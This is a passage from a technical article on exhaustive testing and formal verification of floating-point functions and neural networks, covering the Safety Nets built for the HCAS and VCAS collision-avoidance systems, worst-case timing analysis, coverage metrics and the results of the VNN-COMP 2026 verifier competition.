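Most such errors are tiny. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) compared 13 libraries and found that the worst single-precision hyperbolic sine was off by 2.94 units in the last place, where one unit is the gap between neighbouring floats. Small differences between libraries can still matter, and they mention missed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider as an example.

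The last column of the table shows the results when a program calculates in 64-bit double precision and then rounds to a float. This removes almost all the errors, but the natural logarithm is still wrong on five inputs. A test on a million random floats would have about a 1 in 860 chance of including any of them.

Rounding twice can cause errors even if each step is correct. For example, 3.46 rounds to 3, but rounding it first to one decimal place gives 3.5, which then rounds to 4. An exhaustive test therefore covers only the output format tested. According to *RLibm-MultiRound* (2025), the sine function in CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded functions, gives more than 200 million wrong results when a program rounds its output to a 31-bit format. An exhaustive test also covers only the rounding rule tested. AMD's single-precision hyperbolic tangent is correct on every float when rounding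 to the nearest value, but Gladman and colleagues found that when rounding towards zero, it returns exactly 1 for an input near 9.01, although the true value is slightly below 1.

Lim and Nagarakatte also used exhaustive checking to build better functions. For each input, they calculated the interval of double-precision values that round to the correct float. They took a sample of inputs and used a linear-programming solver to find a polynomial whose values fell inside the sample's intervals. They checked this polynomial on all the inputs, added any failures to the sample and tried again, much as Ehlers and Müller did when searching for sorting networks. For sin(πx), periodicity and symmetry reduce the four billion inputs to about 110 million between 0 and 1/512. Two short polynomials, one for the sine and one for the cosine, cover all of these. The finished library was correct on every float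 for all ten functions. On average, it was 1.1 times as fast as glibc's single-precision functions, although its logarithms were slower.

### Where correct rounding stands now

Correct rounding has since reached ordinary software. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions*, a series of mailing-list updates on the comparison by Gladman and colleagues, Zimmermann (2025) counted 21 correctly rounded single-precision functions in glibc in February 2025 and 31 in September. Gladman and colleagues found that every one-argument single-precision function in LLVM's library was also correctly rounded. In August 2026, Zimmermann reported further additions to both libraries and that Intel now offers correctly rounded versions of some functions under separate names, such as `cr_log`. The C standard has reserved names of this form. Lee, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Ziv*, expect the next IEEE floating-point standard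 to require correct rounding for core functions.

Some functions in Nvidia's CUDA library, which runs on graphics processors, do not always round their results correctly, but testing every input still gives a firm bound on the error. In the version that Gladman and colleagues tested, the single-precision exponential was never off by more than 1.94 units in the last place.

A function of two floats has up to 2^64 input pairs. Testing them all at a billion per second, far slower than the supercomputer in the first section, would take about 585 years, and each test of a power function also needs a high-precision reference value. Gladman and colleagues therefore search for inputs that produce large errors. Their program repeatedly splits the domain, samples each part and continues in the 20 parts with the largest errors. The largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the worst error.

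One-argument functions in double precision also have up to 2^64 inputs. Testing only some of them can find serious faults, but nobody knows how many remain. In August 2026, Zimmermann reported that the inverse hyperbolic cosine in Musl, another C library, returns about 8.23 for an input near −2.5 million, where the function is undefined. Lee and colleagues tested three new functions, for formats with at least 64 bits, on a billion random inputs, which is at most one in 18 billion of those possible.

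Even so, Zimmermann's update of February 2026 reports that at least one library has a correctly rounded double-precision version of every one-argument function in the C99 standard except four. These versions can't be tested on every input, so they need an argument about the inputs that are hardest to round, whose exact results lie extremely close to the boundary between two roundings. According to *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025), CORE-MATH's double-precision functions either return a correctly rounded result or print an error if they encounter an unknown hardest case.

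These functions produce correct output, but they are not data-oblivious. CORE-MATH's exponential first calculates a quick approximation with a known error bound. If the bound shows that the error cannot change the rounded result, the function returns at once. Otherwise, it recalculates with more precision, so some inputs take longer than others. Lim and Nagarakatte's natural logarithm uses bits of the input as a table index to choose among 1,024 polynomials, so the memory addresses it reads depend on the input.

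### Neurons as truth tables

A neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. If the inputs can take only a few values, a table can store every possible output. For example, suppose three inputs a, b and c are each 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs 1 when 0.7a − 0.4b + 0.5c is at least 0.6:

| a, b, c | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
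| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The eight output bits describe the neuron completely, so the hardware no longer needs the weights. *LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) builds whole networks this way on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. It trains each neuron with ordinary floating-point weights, runs it on every combination of input bits and stores the results in a table. One neuron with six one-bit inputs needs 320 bits for its weights and scaling factors but only 64 bits for its table.

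A neuron with X input bits needs a table with 2^X entries. The basic building block of these FPGAs is a small table with six input bits and one output bit. Umuroglu and colleagues estimate that a neuron with X input bits and Y output bits needs

(Y/3) × (2^(X−4) − (−1)^X)

of these blocks. Six inputs of two bits each, with a two-bit output, take 170 blocks. A neuron with 32 input bits and one output bit would take about 89 million, while the largest chip listed by Akhauri (2019), in *Exposing Hardware Building Blocks to Machine Learning Frameworks*, has about 2.5 million. Three 16-bit inputs and a 16-bit output, which is a modest neuron by ordinary standards, would need a table of 4.5 × 10^15 bits.

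Umuroglu and colleagues therefore limit each neuron to 15 input bits, by connecting it to only a few neurons in the previous layer and using at most a few bits per connection. Their networks produce an output in less than 15 nanoseconds. On a particle physics task, the networks sort jets of particles into five classes from 16 measurements, with 67.8% to 71.8% accuracy.

If every table matches its trained neuron and the wiring is right, the circuit computes exactly the same function as the trained network. The argument resembles the one for merge sorts, where correct merges produce a correct sort, except that a neuron has no specification of its own as a merge does. Checking the tables therefore shows only that the hardware reproduces the network, which still misclassifies more than a quarter of the jets. It is also hard to test the whole network on every input, because even the smallest physics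 network takes 16 inputs of four bits each, giving 2^64 possible combinations.

### Rounding the inputs to a grid

Some networks have few inputs but receive them as floats, which makes the combinations too numerous to test. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, add a step that rounds each input to a grid before the network runs. If f is the original network and q is the rounding step, the deployed system computes f(q(x)). For evenly spaced grid values with spacing s and offset b, the rounding is

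q(x) = round((x − b)/s) × s + b.

When the values are unevenly spaced, q maps each input to the nearest one. The network receives only grid points, however many inputs the sensors can deliver, and a tester can run it on every grid point.

Jia and Rinard tried checking every case for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. ACAS X is a family of such systems meant to replace TCAS II. ACAS Xa tells pilots to climb or descend, while ACAS Xu also issues turn advisories and is meant for uncrewed aircraft. ACAS X's designers model encounters between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a model of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. They calculate a score in advance for every advisory in every state on a grid, and the aircraft follows the highest-scoring advisory. Because the score tables are too large for most avionics computers, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce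 them in less memory.

The horizontal version has five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. Jia and Rinard's networks took as input the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and heading relative to the aircraft carrying the system, and the speeds of both. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and four for each speed, the grid has 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 points. Running the larger of two networks on all of them took 0.866 seconds on one processor core. In use, the rounding step added about 2% to the running time.

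One safety property requires a strong left turn when an intruder is close and in a certain position, even if the previous advisory was weak right. Only 60 grid points meet its conditions, and checking them took 0.002 seconds. ReluVal, a tool that reasons about a network without enumerating its inputs, took 171 seconds on the larger network. But the two checks cover different systems. ReluVal analyses the original network over a continuous region, while enumeration works only because the deployed system rounds its inputs first. For that system, the 60 runs determine whether the property holds for every real-valued input that meets the conditions.

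Rounding doesn't change the output at the grid points, where f(q(x)) equals f(x). Elsewhere, the system responds to a slightly different encounter from the real one. Adjacent angles on the grid are 9 degrees apart, so the rounded bearing can be off by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet, a 4.5-degree error misplaces the intruder sideways by about 1,570 feet. Jia and Rinard cite earlier simulations in which using the nearest table entry still gave effective advisories. They also suggest a finer grid, with the network filling in between the table's points. Doubling the number of values for each of the five inputs would give about 28 million grid points, which would take roughly half a minute to check at the same speed.

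Compressing the table into a network causes a separate loss of accuracy. The smaller network chose the same advisory as the table at 96.87% of grid points, and the larger one at 98.54%. The larger network was wrong at about 12,600 points. Checking every grid point finds these errors and gives the correct advisory for each.

### Safety Nets: storing every error

A Safety Net stores those corrections alongside the network. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified, open-source systems modelled on early prototypes of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. They compared the network with the original table at every grid point and put every disagreement into a separate lookup table. In use, the system rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point. If the lookup table contains that point, the system returns the stored advisory.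 Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

HCAS consists of 40 subsystems, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous advisories. Each takes a distance and two angles as inputs, on a grid of 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 points. VCAS has nine subsystems, one per previous advisory. Each takes the relative altitude, the vertical speeds of both aircraft and the time to closest approach, on a grid of 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 = 4,053,465 points.

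Christensen and colleagues trained and tested each network on the whole grid. Machine-learning researchers normally hold back some data to test a network on new cases, but here there are no new cases, so overfitting does no harm. The team trained every network five times and kept the best result. Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subsystems | 40 | 9 |
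| Grid points per subsystem | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Grid points in total | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Memory in total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The list of corrections has about 7,500 entries for HCAS and 810,000 for VCAS. A less accurate network would need a longer list, but the combined system would still match the table at every grid point.

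Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 GiB or more that a table-based ACAS X needs, and with the 512 MB of memory in one flight management computer. But the 4 GiB table covers a much larger problem than HCAS or VCAS. A fairer comparison is with a plain array that stores a one-byte advisory for each of the same grid points. It would give the same answers and take about 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the Safety Nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format for the corrections would reduce the VCAS Safety Net to about 20 MiB, but an array with half a byte per point, enough for nine advisories, would need about 17 MiB. At this scale, the experiment demonstrates a verification method more than a memory saving.

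### What "100% correct" covers

Christensen and colleagues describe the combined system as 100% correct across the discretised input space. The sweep supports this claim, which covers only the grid points. Between them, the output is predictable because the system rounds its inputs, but there is no statement of which output is right. The original table-based systems interpolate the scores between neighbouring grid points, so they may choose a different advisory from the Safety Net. The grid points are far apart at long range. HCAS has them at 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so it treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were 3,900 feet closer. HCAS also assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, whereas the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots.

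The claim also relies on the table as ground truth. If the model used to produce the table includes a bad assumption, such as an unrealistic delay before the pilot reacts, the Safety Net reproduces the resulting advice. The deployed network must also give the same answers as it did during the sweep, but differences in floating-point rounding can change them.

The running time is less well supported than the outputs. The corrections are stored in a k-d tree, which repeatedly splits a set of points along one coordinate at a time. The search path depends on the point being looked up, so the lookup is data-dependent. Christensen and colleagues measured averages of 20.2 ± 4.3 microseconds for HCAS and 46.4 ± 13.0 for VCAS, over 5,000 samples per subsystem. One advisory is due each second, which is more than 20,000 times longer than either average. However, these averages do not establish a worst-case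 execution time, and the tests ran on a desktop processor rather than avionics hardware.

Because the grid is finite, a better measurement would be to time every point once. At the average speeds, this would take about 45 seconds for HCAS and half an hour for VCAS. It would exercise every path through the tree, although the state of the processor's caches could still change the measured times.

Christensen and colleagues also describe an earlier kind of Safety Net that covers continuous regions. Its builders divided the input space into 304,000 three-dimensional boxes. They then used verification tools to try to prove that the network would give only advisories consistent with the table everywhere inside each box. Any box without a proof went into the lookup table. This removes the gaps between grid points, but the builders had to restrict the problem to a single time value and one fixed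 speed for each aircraft. The newer version covers all the time values of both simplified systems, but only at isolated points.

### Agreement at each step and safety over time

A collision-avoidance system is meant to keep aircraft apart, and matching a table doesn't guarantee this. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next input and may change the next advisory. A property of one network evaluation, such as "turn if the intruder is straight ahead", is called open-loop. Proving that the aircraft never come too close requires analyzing a closed-loop property, which depends on how the network and the motion of both aircraft interact.

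Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop of an early prototype with 45 networks. They made assumptions that favoured the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately. A near-collision means that the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation. Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid, then worked backwards:

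1. Divide all the near-collisions into 1,267,200 cells, according to the positions, speeds, headings and previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are also closing vertically.
2. For each cell, calculate exactly which states could lead into it one second later under the advisory in force.
3. Run the networks on the grid points that cover those earlier states, and discard any for which they would have issued a different advisory.
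4. Repeat the process from the remaining states. If none remain, that cell is safe. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, outside the system's range, then a normal encounter can end in a near-collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Rounding could have created a false alarm, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. Near-collisions still occurred. In one, a fast intruder approaches from behind while the slower aircraft is already moving out of its way, and the system turns the slower aircraft back into the intruder's path. In another, the advisory flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near-collision, just as the bearing wraps round from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles describe the same direction but are opposite extremes of the network's input.

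Simulation would probably have missed the more unusual cases. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters for each of two situations. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When they were also closing vertically, the average was 0.07, and the aircraft with the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second in those near-collisions. The backward search found a near-collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

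Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe under narrower conditions. With fixed speeds of 200 feet per second for the aircraft carrying the system and 185 for the intruder, the proof took about a minute. They also proved it safe when the aircraft carrying the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder at any speed up to 1,200, after checking 3.7 million cells in about 32 minutes. The standards cover speeds only up to 600 knots, or 1,013 feet per second, so most of the 1,000-to-1,200 range is outside them. Both proofs check the separation only once a second. In that time, two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would get 2,400 feet closer, so they could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran note that a more conservative analysis could cover the time in between.

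They tested the networks, not the original table, so their result doesn't show whether the table has the same faults. If it does, a Safety Net would preserve them exactly. A network that sometimes differs from the table could also be safe, because a different advisory may still keep the aircraft apart. Checking every grid point against the table therefore can't replace a closed-loop analysis.

### How fast the domain grows

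HCAS and VCAS cover only part of what the standards require. Christensen and colleagues estimate that comparable grids for the full systems would have about 1.3 × 10^8 states per subsystem for ACAS Xa and 1.2 × 10^9 for ACAS Xu. Much of the increase for ACAS Xu comes from letting both speeds vary. The following times assume a million cases per second, roughly the speed of Jia and Rinard's larger network on one core.

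| Component | Cases | Time to run them all |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron with 15 input bits | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |
| One HCAS subsystem | 53,792 | 0.05 seconds |
| One VCAS subsystem | 4,053,465 | 4 seconds |
| One full ACAS Xu subsystem | 1.2 × 10^9 | 20 minutes |
| Function of one float | 4.3 × 10^9 | 72 minutes |
| Function of two floats | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years |

Exhaustive testing is therefore still feasible for a full ACAS Xu subsystem, but storage is harder. Even at one byte per state, an array for each subsystem would take about 1.1 GiB, so compression would be more useful than it is for HCAS. If a network again got 99.65% of the states right, about 4.2 million states per subsystem would need correction.

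A camera image is far beyond this range. At 640 by 640 pixels in 8-bit colour, slightly larger than the frame in the first section, it has 2^9,830,400 possible values. Coarser rounding barely helps, since even one bit per colour value leaves 2^1,228,800 possible images. Reducing the count to 2^64, the number of pairs of floats, would mean shrinking the image to 8 by 8 pixels in black and white, far too little detail for a pedestrian detector.

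## Dense neural networks: fixed operations, unproved answers

A pedestrian detector has far too many possible inputs to test one by one, but its arithmetic is about as regular as a sorting network's. In an ordinary neural network with a fixed input size, a forward pass (one evaluation from input to output) performs the same multiplications and additions for every input. Engineers can use this regularity to bound the running time in advance, but it doesn't help them show that the answer is right.

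### Counting the operations

In a dense layer, every neuron uses every input. A layer with three inputs and two neurons computes

y₁ = relu(w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + b₁)

y₂ = relu(w₂₁x₁ + w₂₂x₂ + w₂₃x₃ + b₂)

where training sets the weights w and the biases b, and relu(z) is the larger of z and 0. This takes six multiplications, six additions and two maximum operations. If all three inputs are zero, every product is zero too, but the program still computes all six. A layer with n inputs and m neurons always takes nm multiplications.

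Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image, are just as regular. Applying 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels to every position of a 640 by 640 colour frame takes 27 × 16 × 409,600 multiplications, about 177 million, whether the frame shows an empty road or a crowded crossing.

The input affects which neurons output zero, but the trace stays the same as long as the code computes each maximum without a branch and never skips multiplications by zero. Some fast implementations skip them and are therefore data-dependent.

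### From fixed operations to a time bound

Networks process tensors, which are arrays of numbers with one or more dimensions. If the size of every tensor is known, a compiler can give each one a fixed place in memory before the program runs. ONNX is a widely used file format for trained networks, and its *Semantics of Shape Annotations* document describes known sizes as the basis for this memory planning. Kirschner, Dudzik and Becker (2024) point out in *Work-in-Progress* that a network has no input-dependent branches, so a compiler can also fix the schedule by calculating a start time for every piece of work.

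Common software for running networks loses this advantage. TensorFlow Lite needs an operating system and a runtime with a garbage collector. These rule out static timing analysis, which bounds a program's running time by examining every path through its machine code. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (Pearce, Yang and colleagues, 2020) therefore introduces Keras2C, a tool that translates a trained network into plain C. The code loops over the layers, the neurons in each layer and the connections into each neuron, and the network's architecture fixes the number of repetitions.

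They tested it on a network with 24,320 connections that steers a model racing car and has to deliver a command every 100 milliseconds. On Patmos, a processor designed for timing analysis, the proven worst case was 82.83 milliseconds with fixed-point arithmetic. With floating-point arithmetic, whose timing is harder to predict, the bound rose to 3,235 milliseconds, far too long for the deadline. In a separate comparison on a Raspberry Pi, TensorFlow Lite was ten times as fast as the generated C on average, at 0.096 milliseconds against 0.98, but over a million runs its slowest took 2.27 milliseconds, against 1.40 for the generated C.

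ACETONE is a similar C code generator for aviation. It originally produced code for a single processor core, and Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, extended it to several. Their version works in four steps:

1. Estimate the worst-case execution time of each layer with OTAWA, a timing analysis tool.
2. Draw the network as a graph, with a transfer delay on each connection between layers.
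3. Assign every layer to a core and give it a start time. A layer may run on several cores if repeating it is quicker than sending its result.
4. Generate C code for each core, with flags in shared memory that make a core wait until its data is ready.

The test network was based on GoogLeNet, an image classifier with blocks of four parallel branches. Times are in billions of processor cycles.

| | One core | Four cores | Saving |
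| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analysed, whole network | 29.0 | 26.8 | 8% |
| Analysed, parallel part only | 4.81 | 2.60 | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 | 2.22 | 8% |
| Measured, parallel part only | 0.272 | 0.186 | 31% |

Four cores save little overall because two early convolutional layers, which have no parallel branches, take 83% of the analysed time. The analysed times are about twelve times as long as the measured ones, but this gap is not a safety margin because the analysis was for a different processor. OTAWA doesn't support the chip used for the measurements.

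The measurements also show that fixed operations can take varying amounts of time. In one of ten runs, a layer that only joins arrays took about twice as long as in the others. Loading the input took more than three times as long when four cores did it at once, because they competed for the same memory. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues add a margin to every layer's time rather than analyse this interference, so the four-core bound holds only if the margin is large enough.

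Kirschner and colleagues propose hardware that avoids the problem. Each core works in its own local memory, and a single component moves data to and from the shared memory on a precomputed schedule. Graphics processors, which most networks run on, often share memory with the main processor and are much harder to analyse. As of 2024, the team had built most of the hardware but not the compiler.

### A safety profile for ONNX

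A time bound is of little use if the code does not compute the same function as the trained network. In *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*, Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti (2023) warn that ordinary tools can change a network while exporting it, or reduce the precision of some multiplications without the user requesting it. They consider this acceptable for most products but not for highly safety-critical ones.

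*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) explains that an ONNX file lists a network's operations in an order that respects their dependencies, and that each entry names an operator and its version. The SONNX working group, whose members include Airbus and Thales, is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX that defines the operators exactly. Jenn said in the 2026 conference talk *SONNX* that the group wants to meet certification needs without departing from the ONNX standard.

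Critical Software's *Dependable AI* describes two results from the SONNX group. For individual operators, researchers wrote a mathematical definition and a lower-level one close to the code, then proved that the lower-level definition faithfully implements the mathematical one. For whole graphs, they proved that an implementation is deterministic and follows the formal definition. The first result was published as *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, with code that covers only some operators.

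Two features of ONNX can undo the fixed structure. A tensor's dimension may be a name whose value is known only at run time, and the operators `If` and `Loop` can make the operations performed depend on the data. Neither Jenn's summary nor Critical Software's contains a rule for these features. Some makers of embedded chips already restrict them. STMicroelectronics requires input and output tensors of fixed size, and the *Model Compatibility Guide* from the chip company SiMa leaves out operators that define control flow.

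*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) calls the profile promising but dependent on support from qualified tools, meaning tools approved for certified development. That project used standard ONNX and rebuilt the network in Scade, a design tool for critical software.

### Why running every line proves little

Avionics developers judge the completeness of their tests partly by code coverage. For the most critical software, they use modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, which requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision by itself. Suppose a car brakes if the radar or the camera reports an obstacle and the car is moving. Four tests are enough:

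| Radar | Camera | Moving | Brake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |

The first two rows differ only in the radar, the middle two only in the camera, and the last two only in whether the car is moving.

A branch-free forward pass executes every instruction on every input, so a single photograph achieves full code coverage. Coverage would still be full if all the weights were zero. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) write in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that the flow of control does not represent what the network has learned.

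Researchers have therefore proposed measuring coverage of the neurons' values. The simplest version counts a neuron as covered if its value exceeds a threshold in at least one test. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) compares several versions. The following results are for the image classifier ResNet20 and its standard set of 10,000 test images.

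| What the tests must achieve | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| Every neuron exceeds 0 | 100% |
| Every neuron exceeds 0.75 | 14% |
| Every neuron reaches each of 1,000 sections of its usual range | 71% |
| Every neuron goes above and below the range seen in training | 6% |
| A sign change in one group of neurons independently changes the sign of a group in the next layer | 25% |

The same set of images therefore looks complete or badly inadequate, depending on the measure. ResNet20 misclassified 31% of the images even though the set scored 100% on the first measure. Sun and colleagues note that a few inputs can be enough to reach 100% on that measure. They proposed the stricter measure in the last row, modelled on MC/DC.

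These measures can still help testers find weak spots. Sun and colleagues used theirs to generate tests that exposed adversarial examples, meaning nearly identical images that the network classifies differently. Usman and colleagues divided each neuron's range into ten sections and found that simulated runway images exercised only 62% of the sections in an aircraft-taxiing network. The figure for ResNet20 was 99%, which suggests that the runway images lacked variety. But high coverage provides no evidence that the outputs are correct.

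### Why a few chosen inputs are not enough

The zero-one principle relies on minimum and maximum operations, and a neural network also adds and multiplies. Even two neurons are enough to defeat a test of the extreme inputs. Consider

f(x) = relu(x) − 2 relu(x − 0.5)

for x between 0 and 1, with the requirement that f(x) never exceed 0.1.

| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
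| f(x) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The requirement holds at 0 and 1 but fails everywhere between 0.1 and 0.9.

Adding more test points doesn't solve the problem if the tester chooses them without looking at the weights. With three neurons, we can build

g(x) = [relu(x − a) − 2 relu(x − a − h) + relu(x − a − 2h)] / h,

which is zero except between a and a + 2h, where it rises to 1 and falls again. We can make this spike narrow enough to fit between any two neighbouring test points. The network then passes every test and still breaks the requirement. Unless the tester can try every value, as on the coarse grids of the previous section, a proof has to use the weights.

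### Networks that can only rise

The function f rises and then falls because one of its weights is negative. If all the weights in a ReLU network are zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output, whatever the signs of the biases. Such a network is monotone, like the min-max programs used for medians.

A monotone network needs only two tests to bound its output over a whole box of inputs. If each input xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ, then

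f(l₁, …, lₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ f(u₁, …, uₙ).

For example, suppose a controller calculates a braking demand from the closing speed a and the nearness b of an obstacle, both scaled from 0 to 1:

demand = relu(a + 2b − 1) + relu(0.5a − 0.2).

If a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.5 and 0.7, the lowest demand is 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 and the highest is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. These bounds are exact, since both corners belong to the box. With 1,000 inputs, checking two of the box's 2^1,000 corners would still be enough.

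However, the network can represent far fewer functions, and it can't represent f or any other function that rises and then falls. A detector that was monotone in every pixel would give its highest score to a completely white frame, so this design is unsuitable for recognising pedestrians.

Monotonicity suits a braking controller better, because a closer or faster-approaching obstacle should never reduce the braking. An input that should reduce the output, such as distance, can enter with its sign reversed. However, a ReLU network with no negative weights is also convex, so once its output starts rising with an input, it can't level off. To level off at full braking, it needs another non-decreasing operation, such as min(z, 1).

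### Bounding ordinary networks

For an ordinary network, a verifier can calculate bounds on every neuron, layer by layer. The simplest method uses intervals. For f, with x between 0 and 1:

1. relu(x) is between 0 and 1.
2. x − 0.5 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so relu(x − 0.5) is between 0 and 0.5.
3. −2 relu(x − 0.5) is between −1 and 0.
4. The sum is between −1 and 1.

This bound is valid but loose, since f stays between 0 and 0.5. To reach 1, f would need x = 1 in its first term and x ≤ 0.5 in its second. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, even though both use the same x.

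Linear bounds keep this connection. For every z, relu(z) ≥ 0.5z, so

f(x) ≤ x − 2 × 0.5(x − 0.5) = 0.5,

which is the exact maximum. Any slope from 0 to 1 would give a valid bound, but slopes of 0 and 1 both give a maximum of 1. α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, adjusts the slopes automatically to tighten the result.

In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave a gap, and the verifier then splits the problem into cases. In f, only the second neuron is unstable, meaning it can be either on or off within the box. If x ≤ 0.5, the neuron is off and f(x) = x. If x ≥ 0.5, it is on and f(x) = 1 − x. Both cases have a maximum of 0.5. With k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k cases, but with good bounds the verifier settles many of them without splitting further.

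*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback for networks too large for exact analysis. The tool runs the network on sampled inputs and gives a guarantee that holds only with a certain probability.

### How hard the problem is

Verification is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, because they can encode logic puzzles. In a puzzle called 3-SAT, each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, B is false or C is true", and a solution must satisfy at least one condition in every clause. A network can represent each variable as an input between 0 and 1:

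- For each variable, compute f(x) from above, which is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1. If these values add up to zero, every input is a proper true or false.
- For each clause, use one neuron that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. For the example, this is relu(B − A − C).

The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes both totals zero. A verifier that could always find such an input or prove that none exists could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle. Finding a violation in a ReLU network is NP-complete, and proving that there is none is co-NP-complete, like checking an arbitrary sorting network.

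Many individual cases are much easier. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four verifiers solved all 100 random 3-SAT puzzles in a benchmark. The puzzles had up to 100 variables and were written as networks with one hidden layer.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

The competition tested 13 tools on 3,373 problems in its main track. Each problem combines a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 problems (94%) by proving 1,982 properties and finding violations of 1,182. It had also won the previous year, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Vibecheck, which its developers built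 in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. PyRAT solved 2,679 and NeuralSAT 2,637.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on six of the 24 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
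| CIFAR-100 images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network, but some of those properties let only one pixel vary. The vision transformers are tiny in comparison, but their proposers had removed the problems that a basic method could easily prove. Nearly all of the 209 problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved involve image networks.

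In a smaller track, four tools found violations of all 50 monotonicity properties for ACAS Xu networks. Ordinary training evidently doesn't make a network monotone, so a designer who needs that guarantee has to build it into the network.

Training can make networks easier to verify, but it lowers their accuracy. For one classifier of small photographs, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of test images would keep their correct label if every colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range, compared with an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network with the same design had a proven accuracy of 35.5% and an ordinary accuracy of 57.2%. For the smaller changes, a wider network had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a proven accuracy of only 60.3%. The verifier ran out of time on 14% of that network's images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

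Verifiers can be wrong. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the next best tool managed 123. Anyone can check a claimed violation by running the network, but the competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool finds a violation. The benchmark's proposers had removed most problems with known violations, and they warn that it may not expose incorrect proofs. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect or unsupported answers, and α,β-CROWN had one.

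Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, like the one Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp used for the smallest nine-input sorting network. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, which deployed networks don't use.

### No formula for a pedestrian

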